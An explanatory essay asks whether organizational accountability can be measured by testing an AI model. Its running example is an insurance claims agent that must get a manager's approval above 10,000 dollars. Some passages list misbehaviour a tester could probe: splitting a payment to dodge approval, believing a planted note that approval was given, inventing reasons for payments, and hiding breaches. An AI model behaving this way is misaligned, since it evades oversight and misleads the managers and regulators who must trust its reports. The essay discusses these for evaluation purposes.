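# Can organizational accountability be tested in an AI model?

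## What is organizational accountability, and what would a test of it in a model look like?

Organizational accountability means that an organization and the people who work in it must answer for their conduct to someone entitled to ask about it. For example, a minister answers to parliament, and a physician answers to a disciplinary tribunal. As governments and companies have started using AI in serious decisions, they have written accountability into their AI principles, usually by requiring that a human remain responsible, that a chain of command be maintained, or that a named person sign off.

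Those lists also contain items of another sort, such as truthfulness and robustness. An evaluator can ask a model a few thousand questions, compare the answers with a key, then garble the questions and see how far the score drops. Because accountability appears in the same lists, often in the same grammatical form, readers may wonder whether evaluators could score it the same way or would have to look for it outside the model.

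### Principles about systems and principles about people

NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists six principles, which cover both AI applications and the people responsible for them. Under the reliability principle, the safety, security and robustness of an application "will be subject to testing and assurance". Under the responsibility and accountability principle, "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". Engineers can test an application, but this second principle concerns people, and NATO attached no test to it. A US Senate bill follows the same pattern (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). It would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that personnel monitor autonomous weapons "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use" of them.

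For the chain of command, a good specimen is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of commitments that states can endorse. Its signatories hold that military AI needs to be accountable, including through use "within a responsible human chain of command and control". A chain of command in this sense is the order of authority among people in an organization, through which orders pass down and answers pass up. (AI developers also use the phrase for the ranking of instructions inside a model, for example the developer's above the user's, which is a different thing.)

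A sign-off is a recorded approval by a person with authority, without which an action cannot take effect. For example, the Florida House's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have required an insurer's decision to deny or reduce a claim to be "made by a qualified human professional". The House passed the bill on 5 March 2026, but it died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking entry, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025).

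The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) includes both sorts of principle among its four pillars for AI in national security. Under "assurance", agencies must ensure that their AI technologies are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Under "accountability", commanders, directors and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" for keeping the use of AI within the law on privacy and civil liberties. The memorandum's definitions follow the same split, with reliability defined as "the ability of a system to perform as required" and a chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". The president also ordered officials to submit, within 120 days, standardized methods for testing and evaluating AI. Such methods suit the assurance pillar, but it is much less clear what it would mean to apply them to a chain of command.

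Elsewhere, the same documents are less clear about whether accountability belongs to the organization or the system. The memorandum orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that the military adopts "AI systems that respect the chain of command", which makes respect for the chain sound like a feature of the product. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) has agencies assure that systems are robust, steerable, controllable, "and preserve clear lines of accountability". The subject of "preserve" could be either the agencies or the systems, and if it is the systems, someone could reasonably look for a benchmark.

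### A definition

Whether a benchmark for accountability could exist depends on what the word means, and people use it for nearly anything good. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrow definition instead, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, which can be a single official or a whole organization, must explain and justify to the forum what it has done. The forum, such as a manager, a court, a regulator or a parliament, can question the actor and judge the answers, and its verdict may have good or bad consequences for the actor.

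The relationship has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, how, and with what result, and after a failure it usually has to give reasons as well. The forum can then challenge the information as inadequate or the conduct as illegitimate. Finally, the forum may pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, which can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to explain itself in front of television cameras. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

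Bovens holds that an actor is accountable only if it could face consequences, whether or not any are imposed. Without that possibility, the actor is merely sharing information. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron disagrees. His model case in *Accountability* (2014) is an estate agent buying a house for a client. The agent owes the client an account simply because the business is the client's, even when the client is satisfied and has no thought of dismissing the agent. Being accountable also means supplying the information, in a form the client can understand if possible, rather than leaving the client to find it.

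This disagreement affects how much of accountability a test could capture. Someone who sides with Waldron can treat a full and intelligible account as a large part of accountability, and a tester can at least check whether a system produces one. Bovens would not count the same account as accountability unless someone could act on it.

The narrow definition also distinguishes accountability from transparency and control, and both distinctions matter for AI. Transparency is not enough, because an organization can publish everything it does without any particular forum examining it. Control is broader than accountability, because it includes orders, budgets and rules that direct conduct in advance without requiring anyone to explain it afterwards. Much of what AI policy documents call accountability is control in this sense.

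### A quality of conduct or a relation between parties

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) returned to the broad usage he had earlier set aside and treated it as a separate concept, accountability as a virtue. People who want officials to be accountable often mean this virtue, which includes being open, responsive and willing to answer for what one does. Accountability as a mechanism is the relation between actor and forum. The two can fail separately, because a lack of the virtue shows up as bad behaviour, while a lack of the mechanism shows up as a missing or broken arrangement. An official can behave impeccably where no such arrangement exists. The mechanism can also work on an evasive official with very little of the virtue, if a committee can summon, question and remove them.

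The distinction is older than these terms. Around 1940, two political scientists, Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer, argued over what makes a civil servant responsible. Friedrich emphasized the official's own sense of responsibility and professional standards. Finer wanted "an arrangement of correction and punishment even up to dismissal". Bovens thinks they were partly talking about different things and each was right about his own. A forum needs some standard of good conduct to judge officials by, and that standard has little force unless someone can call them to account for breaching it.

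The charity One World Trust has scored accountability as a virtue in organizations. Each year it rated 30 large international bodies on transparency, participation, evaluation and complaint handling, and published the results as a league table. To rate transparency, its researchers checked, for example, whether an organization answered every request for information within a set time and whether people could appeal a refusal. A benchmark for accountability as a virtue is therefore possible in principle. But its designers have to choose the standards, and Bovens doubts that any single set would work, because what people regard as accountable behaviour varies with the role, the institution and the period. The charity's ratings also partly measured accountability as a mechanism, since an appeals process is an arrangement rather than a way of behaving.

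### An insurer and its claims agent

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as producing text, to settle household claims. The agent reads the claim, the policy and the photographs, then calculates the payment and sends it. A named claims manager must approve any payment above $10,000.

The insurer is the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. The agent's authorization scope is the set of actions the insurer has permitted, which here means paying valid claims of up to 10,000 dollars unaided. The agent contains a model, which is the trained network alone and turns inputs into outputs. The insurer probably rents the model, and the same network may be answering tax questions elsewhere. The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, logs and interface, as this insurer runs it. This includes the instruction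 about 10,000 dollars, the payment tool, any limit the tool itself enforces, and the screen on which the manager clicks to approve. An output test is any test that gives a model inputs and scores the text or actions it produces.

Suppose the agent pays $14,000 on a forged invoice and no manager saw the claim. People will ask several easily confused questions about this.

- Causal responsibility concerns what brought the payment about: the forger, the model's output, perhaps a missing limit in the payment tool.
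- Blame is the judgment that somebody acted wrongly and deserves reproach for it.
- Legal liability is a duty in law to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can fall on the insurer even if no employee did anything wrong.
- Traceability is the ability to reconstruct the payment afterwards from logs and files.

Accountability concerns who has to explain the payment, to which forum, and what that forum can do about it. A complete log would make the payment traceable even if nobody ever read the log. The 10,000-dollar rule is a control because it guides conduct beforehand. The manager becomes accountable for an approval only if someone can later ask her why she gave it.

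Outsiders often struggle to work out whom to question. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways in which forums deal with it. A regulator can treat the company as a single actor and let the company decide who inside it was responsible. It can begin with the chief executive, who then questions the head of claims, who questions the manager, so that everyone in the middle is a forum for those below and an actor toward those above. It can hold any member answerable for the whole organization, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions except in small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each person on their actual contribution, which is the fairest approach but requires the most investigation. In all four, a person or a company gives the account.

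### What a tester could ask, and what a regulator would

A tester with access to the claims agent could write a few hundred invented claims and score questions such as these:

- Given a valid claim for 14,000 dollars, does the agent request approval before paying?
- Does it ever split the sum into two payments of 7,000?
- If a note in the file asserts that the manager has already agreed by telephone, does the agent check?
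- When an auditor asks why it paid 8,200 dollars on some other claim, do its reasons match the documents?
- If it has broken the rule, does it report the breach without prompting?

Approval requests and split payments help show whether the agent stays within its scope. Candour about a breach and reasons that match the file are closer to accountability as a virtue, whether or not a model can have one. All of these measures are proxies for accountability. They are useful, and an insurer would be foolish to deploy an agent that did badly on them. But the auditor in the test is a line of text that stands for a forum. It has no power over the insurer, the manager or anyone else, so the test can imitate informing and questioning but cannot imitate consequences.

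A regulator would start with the company and might not run the model at all. The Florida bills give a fair idea of what it would want to know, although they deal with denied claims and not with large payments. Under the final House text, the human professional would have had to analyze the facts and the policy independently of any AI system, and then review the accuracy of the system's output. The legislature's staff analysis of the Florida House's *HB 527*, as first filed, adds that a denial letter would identify that professional and that the insurer's claims manual would explain how the company uses AI. An earlier bill, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 794* (2025), listed the records to keep: the decider's name and title, the date and time, and the basis of the decision, including any information from an AI system. Carried over to the 10,000-dollar rule, and extended a little, the questions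 would run roughly as follows:

- Who approved this payment, when, and on what basis?
- Did the manager read the claim, or only the agent's summary of it?
- Can she refuse, and how often has she done so?
- To whom does she answer, and what happened after the last bad approval?
- Who set the limit at 10,000 dollars, and who can change it?
- Where can a policyholder complain, and who must reply?

Public auditors already ask organizations that build AI questions of this kind. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog. The GAO surveyed ten officials involved in building ten military AI projects, and its questions covered, among other things, the six "responsible AI" tenets in a 2021 Pentagon memo. Four officials said their projects' requirements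 were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of the ten posts it was allowed. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten surveyed were at an early stage, so the counts are weak evidence about the department as a whole.

The GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the oversight office's responsibilities more clearly and deal with the understaffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October 2026. The GAO, acting as the forum, had informed itself, asked questions and passed judgment, but any consequences would have to come from Congress.

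## Is it a category mistake to look for accountability in a model?

A tester who runs an insurer's model to look for accountability in it may be making what philosophers call a category mistake, which means looking for one kind of thing among things of another kind.

In *Descartes' myth*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) explained category mistakes with the example of a visitor to Oxford who tours the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the University is. The visitor has already seen it, because the University is just the way those places and their staff work together, but mistakenly expected one more building. A child who has watched battalions, batteries and squadrons march past makes the same mistake by asking when the division is coming.

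Ryle also noticed that such mistakes produce odd lists. It would be odd to say that a shopper bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves, when the pair is just those two gloves. "Reliable, robust and accountable" may be a list of this sort. An engineer can learn how reliable a claims agent is by running it. But if accountability is an arrangement that includes the manager, the records and the regulator as well as the agent, then a tester who looks for it by running the agent makes a category mistake, because the agent is only one part of that arrangement.

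According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, nobody has a satisfactory definition of the term. Ryle thought that a sentence like "Saturday is in bed" was meaningless rather than false, and most philosophers of the 1940s and 1950s agreed. W. V. O. Quine dismissed their view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". "This model is accountable" doesn't even sound silly, and people understand it well enough to argue about it. Anyone who thinks it is misguided to look for accountability in a model therefore needs a better reason than that the sentence sounds odd.

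### Skill and status

A better reason comes from John Searle's work on institutions in *Social Ontology* (2006). The physics and chemistry of a piece of paper are not enough to make it a twenty-dollar bill, because people also have to accept it as money. Searle calls this a status function, a function that a thing or person can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. In his parable, a community builds a wall around its dwellings, and the wall decays until only a line of stones remains. If people still accept that they may not cross, the stones keep them from crossing even though they can't physically stop anyone.

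Searle's general formula for status is "X counts as Y in context C". His examples in *Human Social Reality and Language* include the presidency of the United States and his own professorship. Status usually brings what he calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties, permissions and authorizations. Accountability looks like a case of this, since the forum has a right to an explanation and the actor has a duty to give one.

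Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) apply the theory directly to accountability in *No One to Blame*. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a company director, because the position exists only under the rules of an institution that confers it. Nguyen and colleagues hold that being the party who must answer is the same kind of status.

A person can also have the skill without the status. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, against Searle, that someone with surgical skill but no accreditation can do a surgeon's work. That seems right, and it limits what Searle's theory can show. A claims agent might explain its payments better than any manager could. But it would not be subject to anything like a medical board, as an accredited surgeon is, because a board can take away a license only from someone who has one.

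In an example from Searle, a trainer could teach a dog to bark whenever a man carries a ball across a line. The dog would not be seeing touchdowns, because a touchdown exists only for those who can treat the crossing as a score in a game. A benchmark program that counts approval requests in a transcript is in much the same position, since it can count them perfectly even if there is no one to approve them.

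### Two insurers with the same model

The intuition can be made into an argument using what philosophers call supervenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), A supervenes on B when "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". If a forger copied an El Greco down to the last molecule, the copy would have the same colors in the same places, so the arrangement of colors supervenes on the molecules. Authorship does not, since El Greco painted only one of the canvases, and neither does the auction price.

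For a model, the molecules correspond to its complete input-output behavior. For any deployment *d*, let *B(d)* be a table listing every possible input with the probability of each output the model could give. Every score on an output test is calculated from part of this table. So a tester can determine a property *P* from the outputs only if some function *g* gives *P(d) = g(B(d))* for every deployment. If two deployments have the same table but differ in *P*, no such function exists.

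Now take two insurers, Alder and Birch, whose claims agents run on the same rented model with the same instructions. At Alder, payments above $10,000 go to a named claims manager, who can refuse them. The firm records her decisions and reasons, and a regulator can demand the records and fine the firm. At Birch, the requests go to a script that replies "approved" after ten seconds. Birch keeps no records and operates from a place where no regulator or court can reach it. The argument then runs:

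1. A tester can read a property off the outputs only if any two deployments with the same input-output behavior agree on that property.
2. Alder and Birch have the same input-output behavior.
3. Alder is accountable for its payments and Birch is not.
4. Therefore no tester can read accountability off the outputs.

The second step holds even though the two firms' transcripts will differ after a while. They will differ because Alder's manager sometimes refuses a payment and Birch's script never does, so the agents receive different inputs. If Birch's agent received a refusal, it would respond just as Alder's does.

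The third step holds if accountability means a mechanism, since Birch faces no forum. A follower of Waldron could reply that Birch still owes an account to anyone whose business it handles, whether or not they can obtain one. But the table also lacks the facts about contracts and ownership that determine whose business Birch handles.

A longer test would not help, because the table already covers every question anyone could put to the model. Accountability can also change without any change in the model. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) gives the example of Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died, although his death made no change in Xanthippe herself. Similarly, if a legislature abolished Alder's regulator, Alder would become less accountable even though every weight in its model stayed the same.

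Accountability is hard to test in a model because it involves relations to people and institutions outside the model. The word "relational" alone doesn't capture this difficulty, since the same encyclopedia entry warns against treating "relational" as the opposite of "intrinsic". For example, having longer legs than arms is a matter of relations, yet it seems to depend on nothing outside the body.

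This argument may rule out too much, because it seems to apply to accuracy as well, and nobody thinks testing accuracy is a category mistake. Suppose a tester asks both agents whether a human approved a certain payment. Both say yes, which is true at Alder and false at Birch.

Tests of accuracy and accountability differ in how much they depend on the model's outputs. A tester scores accuracy by comparing the outputs with an answer key of facts about the world, so the score depends on both. To test accountability, a tester could also use a file of facts listing Alder's approver, records and regulator, but that file would settle most of the question before anyone ran the model.

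### What the model contributes

Under this argument, the model can still affect accountability. Suppose Alder switches to a model that invents reasons for its payments. The manager, the records and the regulator all remain, but the regulator now receives false information at the first stage of the process and may judge the firm on that basis. Alder's accountability has got worse because of a change that an output test could detect.

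In the notation above, accountability depends on both the model's behavior and the facts about the organization, *O(d)*, so *A(d) = h(B(d), O(d))*. The comparison of the two insurers shows that *O(d)* is indispensable, but it does not show that *B(d)* is irrelevant. The model's behavior is not itself accountability, but it can affect it. No improvement in that behavior would create a regulator at Birch, but accountability at Alder may depend a good deal on whether the agent's explanations are true.

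*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) gives an idea of what a model-based agent could contribute. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part in accountability relationships by giving accounts, demanding accounts from others and using the process to improve. Such an agent would have to act knowing that someone may call it to account, and decide what information to keep for that occasion. Someone demanding an account has to judge when one is due.

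Much of this can be tested. A tester could give the claims agent an unusual claim and see whether it saves the documents an auditor would need, or tell it that a payment was wrong and see whether it handles the next similar claim differently. Good results would mean the agent is fit for use in an accountable organization, and Birch's agent would get the same results.

### Measuring accountability through a proxy

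Scientists often measure one property to infer another. The encyclopedia's entry on supervenience gives the example of the Wiedemann–Franz law, under which a metal's electrical conductivity varies with its thermal conductivity. An engineer who knows the law can measure one and infer the other without making a category mistake. Perhaps approval requests could similarly serve as a proxy for accountability.

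A model's test score could serve as a proxy for organizational accountability only if the two varied together, which is impossible when the test covers the model alone. Alder and Birch rent the same network, which has one score for all its customers, though they may range from scrupulous to lawless.

A score for the deployed system has a better chance of reflecting a firm's accountability, because instructions, tools and permissions do differ between firms. Insurers with conscientious managers may also tend to configure cautious agents. To find out, researchers could inspect fifty insurers, rate their accountability without looking at the agents, score the agents separately, and see whether the ratings and scores agree. They would then have to repeat the study with firms that knew about the score. Unlike the conductivities of a metal, which are linked by a law of nature, caution in agents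 and accountability in firms would be linked only by habit. Once customers began to ask for Alder's settings, Birch could copy them in an afternoon.

Institutions already use proxies for status, which Searle calls status indicators. His examples are police uniforms, wedding rings, marriage certificates and passports. People need them because a person's body doesn't show whether they are married or a police officer. An indicator can mislead by being present without the status, or by being absent when the person has it.

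A status or its indicator can exist without the other. Searle reports Hernando de Soto's observation that in some countries many people hold land without title deeds. Their neighbors accept them as the owners, but no bank will lend against the land. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003), the philosopher Barry Smith imagined the reverse case, in which he kills a homeowner, hides the body and doctors the registry, so that everyone takes him for the owner. Smith said that the killer then counts as the owner without being the owner. Searle replied that even real ownership rests on criteria that people accept, and that those criteria should prevail over what people happen to believe about this house.

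On either view, an investigator has to look beyond the registry entry and the agent's approval requests. Alder's manager might check large payments in a separate accounting system that the agent can't access. The agent would then never ask for approval, and would score badly even though the firm is well run. Birch's agent asks for approval every time, but a script answers its requests.

### Writing the organization into the prompt

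A tester might try to bring the organization into the test by describing it to the model. The instructions could name the manager, set out her powers, explain how the regulator conducts audits and list the penalties. The test would then cover the whole arrangement, at least as described.

The test would measure how well the model obeys an organization described to it, which is worth knowing. An agent that pays $14,000 despite clear instructions to ask first is unlikely to behave better at a real firm. But Birch could paste in Alder's description word for word and earn the same score. In the exchange between Smith and Searle, Smith points out that an IOU records a debt but is not the debt, and that a musical score is not the work. Searle makes a similar point about blindfold chess, where the symbols players use for the pieces do not become the pieces.

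Searle's theory also suggests an objection. If institutional facts exist only insofar as people represent them as existing, a prompt might be able to create one. A corporation, for example, is created by a kind of declaration, and no physical object is the corporation. Alder's board could also adopt the prompt's text as company policy, and the prompt might then be the only written record of the approval rule.

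But it would be a rule because the board and the staff accepted it, not because the model complied with it. If the model ignored the rule, it would still be in force, and Alder would have to explain the breach. A description in a test prompt isn't backed by that kind of acceptance.

### Candor as a quality of conduct

The argument so far has concerned accountability as a mechanism. Bovens's other concept, accountability as a virtue, is a quality of conduct, and Ryle's cricket example fits it better than his University example. A foreigner watching cricket for the first time can see who bowls, bats and keeps wicket, and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, not an extra job, so a spectator can look for it by watching them play.

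Openness in a claims agent would likewise show in how the agent handles claims, for example in whether it mentions the document that counts against its decision. Testers are therefore right to look for it in the agent's behavior. Openness defined by behavior also passes the test that accountability as a mechanism failed, because the agents at Alder and Birch produce the same outputs and so are equally open.

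It is less clear that a model can have a virtue at all. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained on human feedback cannot respond to norms. In this training, people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns from the rankings to give each output a single score, and further training pushes the first model toward outputs with higher scores. Sarma thinks that a genuine agent must treat some boundaries as beyond trade-off and must stop when one of them is threatened, even if going on would score higher. On this view, the training rules out both conditions because it puts every value on one scale, where enough of one value can outweigh any other.

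Sarma compares a courtroom recording with a witness. Both may produce the words "The defendant was at the scene". One can assess the recording only for accuracy, but the witness also has an obligation to tell the truth, which the witness can violate.

The argument is weak where it moves from how a model is trained to how it operates. Training may use a single number, but the trained network doesn't use that number when it answers. It calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software picks from them. The training objective can't settle in advance whether the network now rules out some acts entirely, so that has to be investigated in the network itself. An insurer can also place a barrier outside the model, such as a payment tool that blocks any transfer above 10,000 dollars without a manager's code. Sarma would call that a rule and not a norm, because norms also govern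 situations that no rule-writer foresaw. That objection is fair, but it no longer concerns what training on human feedback can produce.

If Sarma is right, candor scores are still useful in practice. The witness and the recording produce the same words, so an output test could never have told them apart. The scores would still predict how the agent will treat an auditor, which may be all Alder needs, but not how Alder's managers will. Even if the agent is candid, the firm can refuse to hand over the transcripts.

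### Could an AI agent be the one who answers?

In everything above, a person or a company gives the account. Some researchers think an AI agent might one day give it in its own right. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer on entities for practical reasons. On their view, a society could split the bundle, for instance by making an AI agent liable to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

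Leibo and colleagues take their precedent from maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and hear a suit against it, because ships do great damage and their owners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies. If the owners do not appear, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. If the agent then harms somebody, a court could seize its operating capital or "arrest" its software. The proposal concerns persistent agents with a memory and an identity that others can address, not the underlying models.

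Nguyen and colleagues think it is futile to look for accountability in a model. They argue that AI systems cannot be sued like legal persons, be punished like living beings or feel remorse, and that neither engineering nor regulation can change this. They seem to go too far on lawsuits. A legislature that can make a ship a defendant could presumably do the same for a software agent. The theory of status they take from Searle gives no reason why it couldn't, since it covers corporations, which have no bodies.

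Their case is stronger on punishment and remorse, where the disagreement is about what consequences are for. If consequences are meant to compensate victims, freezing an account is enough, whoever or whatever held it, but if they are meant to make the wrongdoer take the judgment seriously, the wrongdoer must have something to lose. Cranefield and Oren suggest a weaker version of the second purpose, in which a rational software agent prioritizes the goals it is accountable for because it is designed to avoid sanctions. That might be enough to guide the agent's conduct, though many people would hesitate to call it answering for a wrong.

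Neither the ship nor the language model can go through all three of Bovens's stages. The ship can suffer a consequence but cannot explain anything, while the claims agent can explain at length but Alder pays any fine for its mistakes. An agent with its own assets, a registered identity and a legal duty to give reasons could in principle go through all three stages, at least if the definition of accountability does not require it to care.

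Even that would not let a tester determine accountability from outputs. Two copies of such an agent would produce the same outputs given the same inputs, even if one had a registered address and an account that a court could freeze, and the other ran on servers that no court could trace. Only the registered copy would be accountable, because that status comes from the registry and the court.

### Which version of the charge survives

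The sentence "this model is accountable" is meaningful. Both sides of the dispute over AI personhood understand such sentences and disagree about when they might be true of an agent. Output tests also bear on accountability, because a model's invented reasons can damage a real accountability process, and tests can detect them.

The distinction between what constitutes accountability and what is evidence of it still holds. Accountability as a mechanism is constituted by the relation between actor and forum. Approval requests, candid answers and tidy reasons are evidence of it, and they are better evidence if they change when that relation changes. Nguyen and colleagues make a related distinction between causes and constitution when they argue that some arrangements leave accountability with nothing to attach to.

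The line is not always sharp. Records are evidence of what the manager decided, but a forum may be unable to judge without them, so keeping them is also part of being accountable. Similarly, Searle discusses landowners who have no deeds. A deed would prove their ownership, but without one they also lack some of the powers that owners normally have.

The distinction doesn't make accountability a matter of opinion either. Searle separates how a fact exists from how people can know it. Money exists only because people accept it, but anyone who thinks a twenty-dollar bill is worth fifty is mistaken. It is also a fact that Birch has no regulator, and a few letters and a site visit would establish it.

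Suppose a tester reports that the agent requested approval for 98 of 100 oversized claims. Reporting this is fine, and Alder's manager would want to know about the other two. But publishing the result as an accountability score of 98 percent would be a category mistake, and Birch could use that score in its marketing.

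## What does a test of the model leave out of the deployed system?

When the claims agent at Alder, the well-run insurer in the earlier comparison, asks for approval of a large payment, other software has to deliver the request to the manager, hold the payment while she decides, and then carry out her decision. A tester who feeds claims to the model and scores its replies leaves out both that software and the manager. Safety engineers and social scientists objected to similar omissions well before insurers had claims agents. They wrote mostly about safety and fairness, and only some of their findings apply to accountability.

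### Where harm arises

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) uses a valve to distinguish reliability from safety. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench, because reliability is the probability that the valve will meet its specification under given conditions. Whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it, and Leveson considers any statement about its safety meaningless without that context. Similarly, a gun that fires reliably may be safe in an empty desert but not in a crowded mall. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and doesn't exist in any single part.

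The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) made a similar argument about AI models in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file, as many honest office emails do. The harm is in the file, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses outside the model, for example in email scanners.

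Their claim is narrower than their title. It mainly concerns misuse, and they allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse images, which are harmful however they are used. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented.

The argument also depends on how little context the model has. A current agent may be able to open the attachment or look up the recipient, so it could answer some safety questions that a chatbot could not. An attacker can still hide the context from it, however. More context would not help in the same way with accountability, because describing a regulator to the agent doesn't create one.

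The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (May 2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and at other times in the system or the circumstances of its use. He thought blanket statements ruling out either approach were unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor ask where a safety question can be answered, while O'Keefe asks where a repair would help. In his sense, accountability is sometimes a model property too. If the agent invents reasons for its payments, retraining the model may be the best way to get true information to Alder's regulator. But a repair can help even where a measurement would be uninformative. Fixing the brakes on one car can make a road safer, but testing them won't show how safe the road is. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions for outputs such as images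 that are harmful in any setting. Accountability seems to have no such exceptions, since no output makes a company accountable in every setting.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people believe safety is a property of the model partly because that would make accountability simple. A company would be liable if its model's safety guarantee failed, and not otherwise. If the harm depends on what several parties did with the model, it is much harder to decide who should pay.

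### People between the output and the outcome

A similar dispute about fairness was under way in 2019, when Selbst, boyd and colleagues published *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They argued that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and not of the tools inside them. Programmers learn to treat a component as a black box, which they describe by its inputs and outputs while ignoring everything around it. In their view, researchers were making a category error by treating fairness as a property of such a box.

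One of their examples is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Its developer might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if the court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But the software only makes a recommendation, and a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. The guarantee may be wrong if the judge follows the recommendation only some of the time, and worthless if the judge also departs from it in a biased way. To promise anything about the court's decisions, the developer would need to account for the judge's behavior.

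Outcomes alone don't show why or how a decision was made either. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. Similarly, Alder's ledger records a $14,000 payment the same way whether the manager studied the claim or clicked "approve" without opening it.

New technology can also change the organization that adopts it. Selbst and colleagues cite the sociologist Steve Barley, who studied the arrival of CT scanners in two otherwise identical hospitals. Radiologists and technicians were already struggling over power, and the scanners started a new dispute over who could run them and interpret the results. A claims agent might start a similar dispute between the claims department and the engineers who configure the agent. Testing the model before the insurer installed it could not reveal that.

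Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, drew on both Leveson's book and the fairness critique to propose three levels of evaluation:

- Capability evaluation covers the technical parts, including the model's outputs, its training data and any filters.
- Human interaction evaluation covers what happens when particular people use the system for particular purposes.
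- Systemic impact evaluation covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

For misinformation, an evaluator would check whether the model produces false statements, whether people believe them, and whether public trust in the media suffers. The first check is a capability evaluation, which Weidinger and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, call "critical, but insufficient". They collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023 and found that most were at the capability level. That count is three years old, but the framework is still in use. For example, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label AI training data, sets out the same three levels.

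The framework's levels trace harm outward from the model, but none covers who is accountable for it. At Alder, a human interaction study might find that the manager approves claims too readily, and a systemic study might find that claims agents have made insurance fraud more common. Neither would establish whether anyone can question the manager. Weidinger and colleagues mention that a broader safety audit may consider organizational governance alongside evaluations.

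### Control from the claims desk to the legislature

Leveson comes closer to the question of who is accountable, because her theory includes the people who control a system. She treats accidents as failures to enforce a constraint, such as the rule that a ferry must close its car deck doors before leaving port. Enforcement runs through a hierarchy. Legislatures pass laws, regulators turn them into standards and certification, company managers turn those into policies and work instructions, and operators or computers control the physical process. Each level sets limits for the one below and depends on its reports. Control can fail at any level because nobody assigned a responsibility, the instructions were bad, people ignored them, or the reports were wrong or late.

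A controller at any level needs a goal, a way to affect the process, an accurate idea of its current state, and a way to observe it. Alder's manager, whose goal is to stop bad payments, needs the power to refuse them, some understanding of the claim, and access to the documents. If she sees only the agent's summary, her control depends heavily on the model, and a tester could usefully measure how accurate its summaries are. But the tester could not learn from the summaries whether her refusal would stop the payment.

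Reports can also mislead people who are doing their jobs properly. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, instruments indicated that a valve had moved when it had not, because the wiring showed only that power had reached the valve. Leveson also describes the loss of a Milstar military satellite after a typing error in data loaded into the launch vehicle's software. Each developer thought someone else was testing the software with the actual data, but nobody was. To find that fault, an investigator would have to look at how the team divided the testing.

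This kind of control overlaps with accountability but is not the same. The incident reports and audits that go up the hierarchy can inform a forum, and legal penalties can provide the consequences that Bovens requires. But Leveson doesn't think safety always requires government regulation, and would prefer companies to take responsibility themselves. A company could therefore control its hazards well without having to answer to anyone outside it.

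### What happens to an approval

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of whether software does what a person has approved and stops what a person has rejected. The model, the harness and the workflow were tested separately. The model chooses an action. The harness is the software that passes the model's requests to its tools, pauses for approval and then resumes. The workflow is the series of steps that routes a person's decision to the action.

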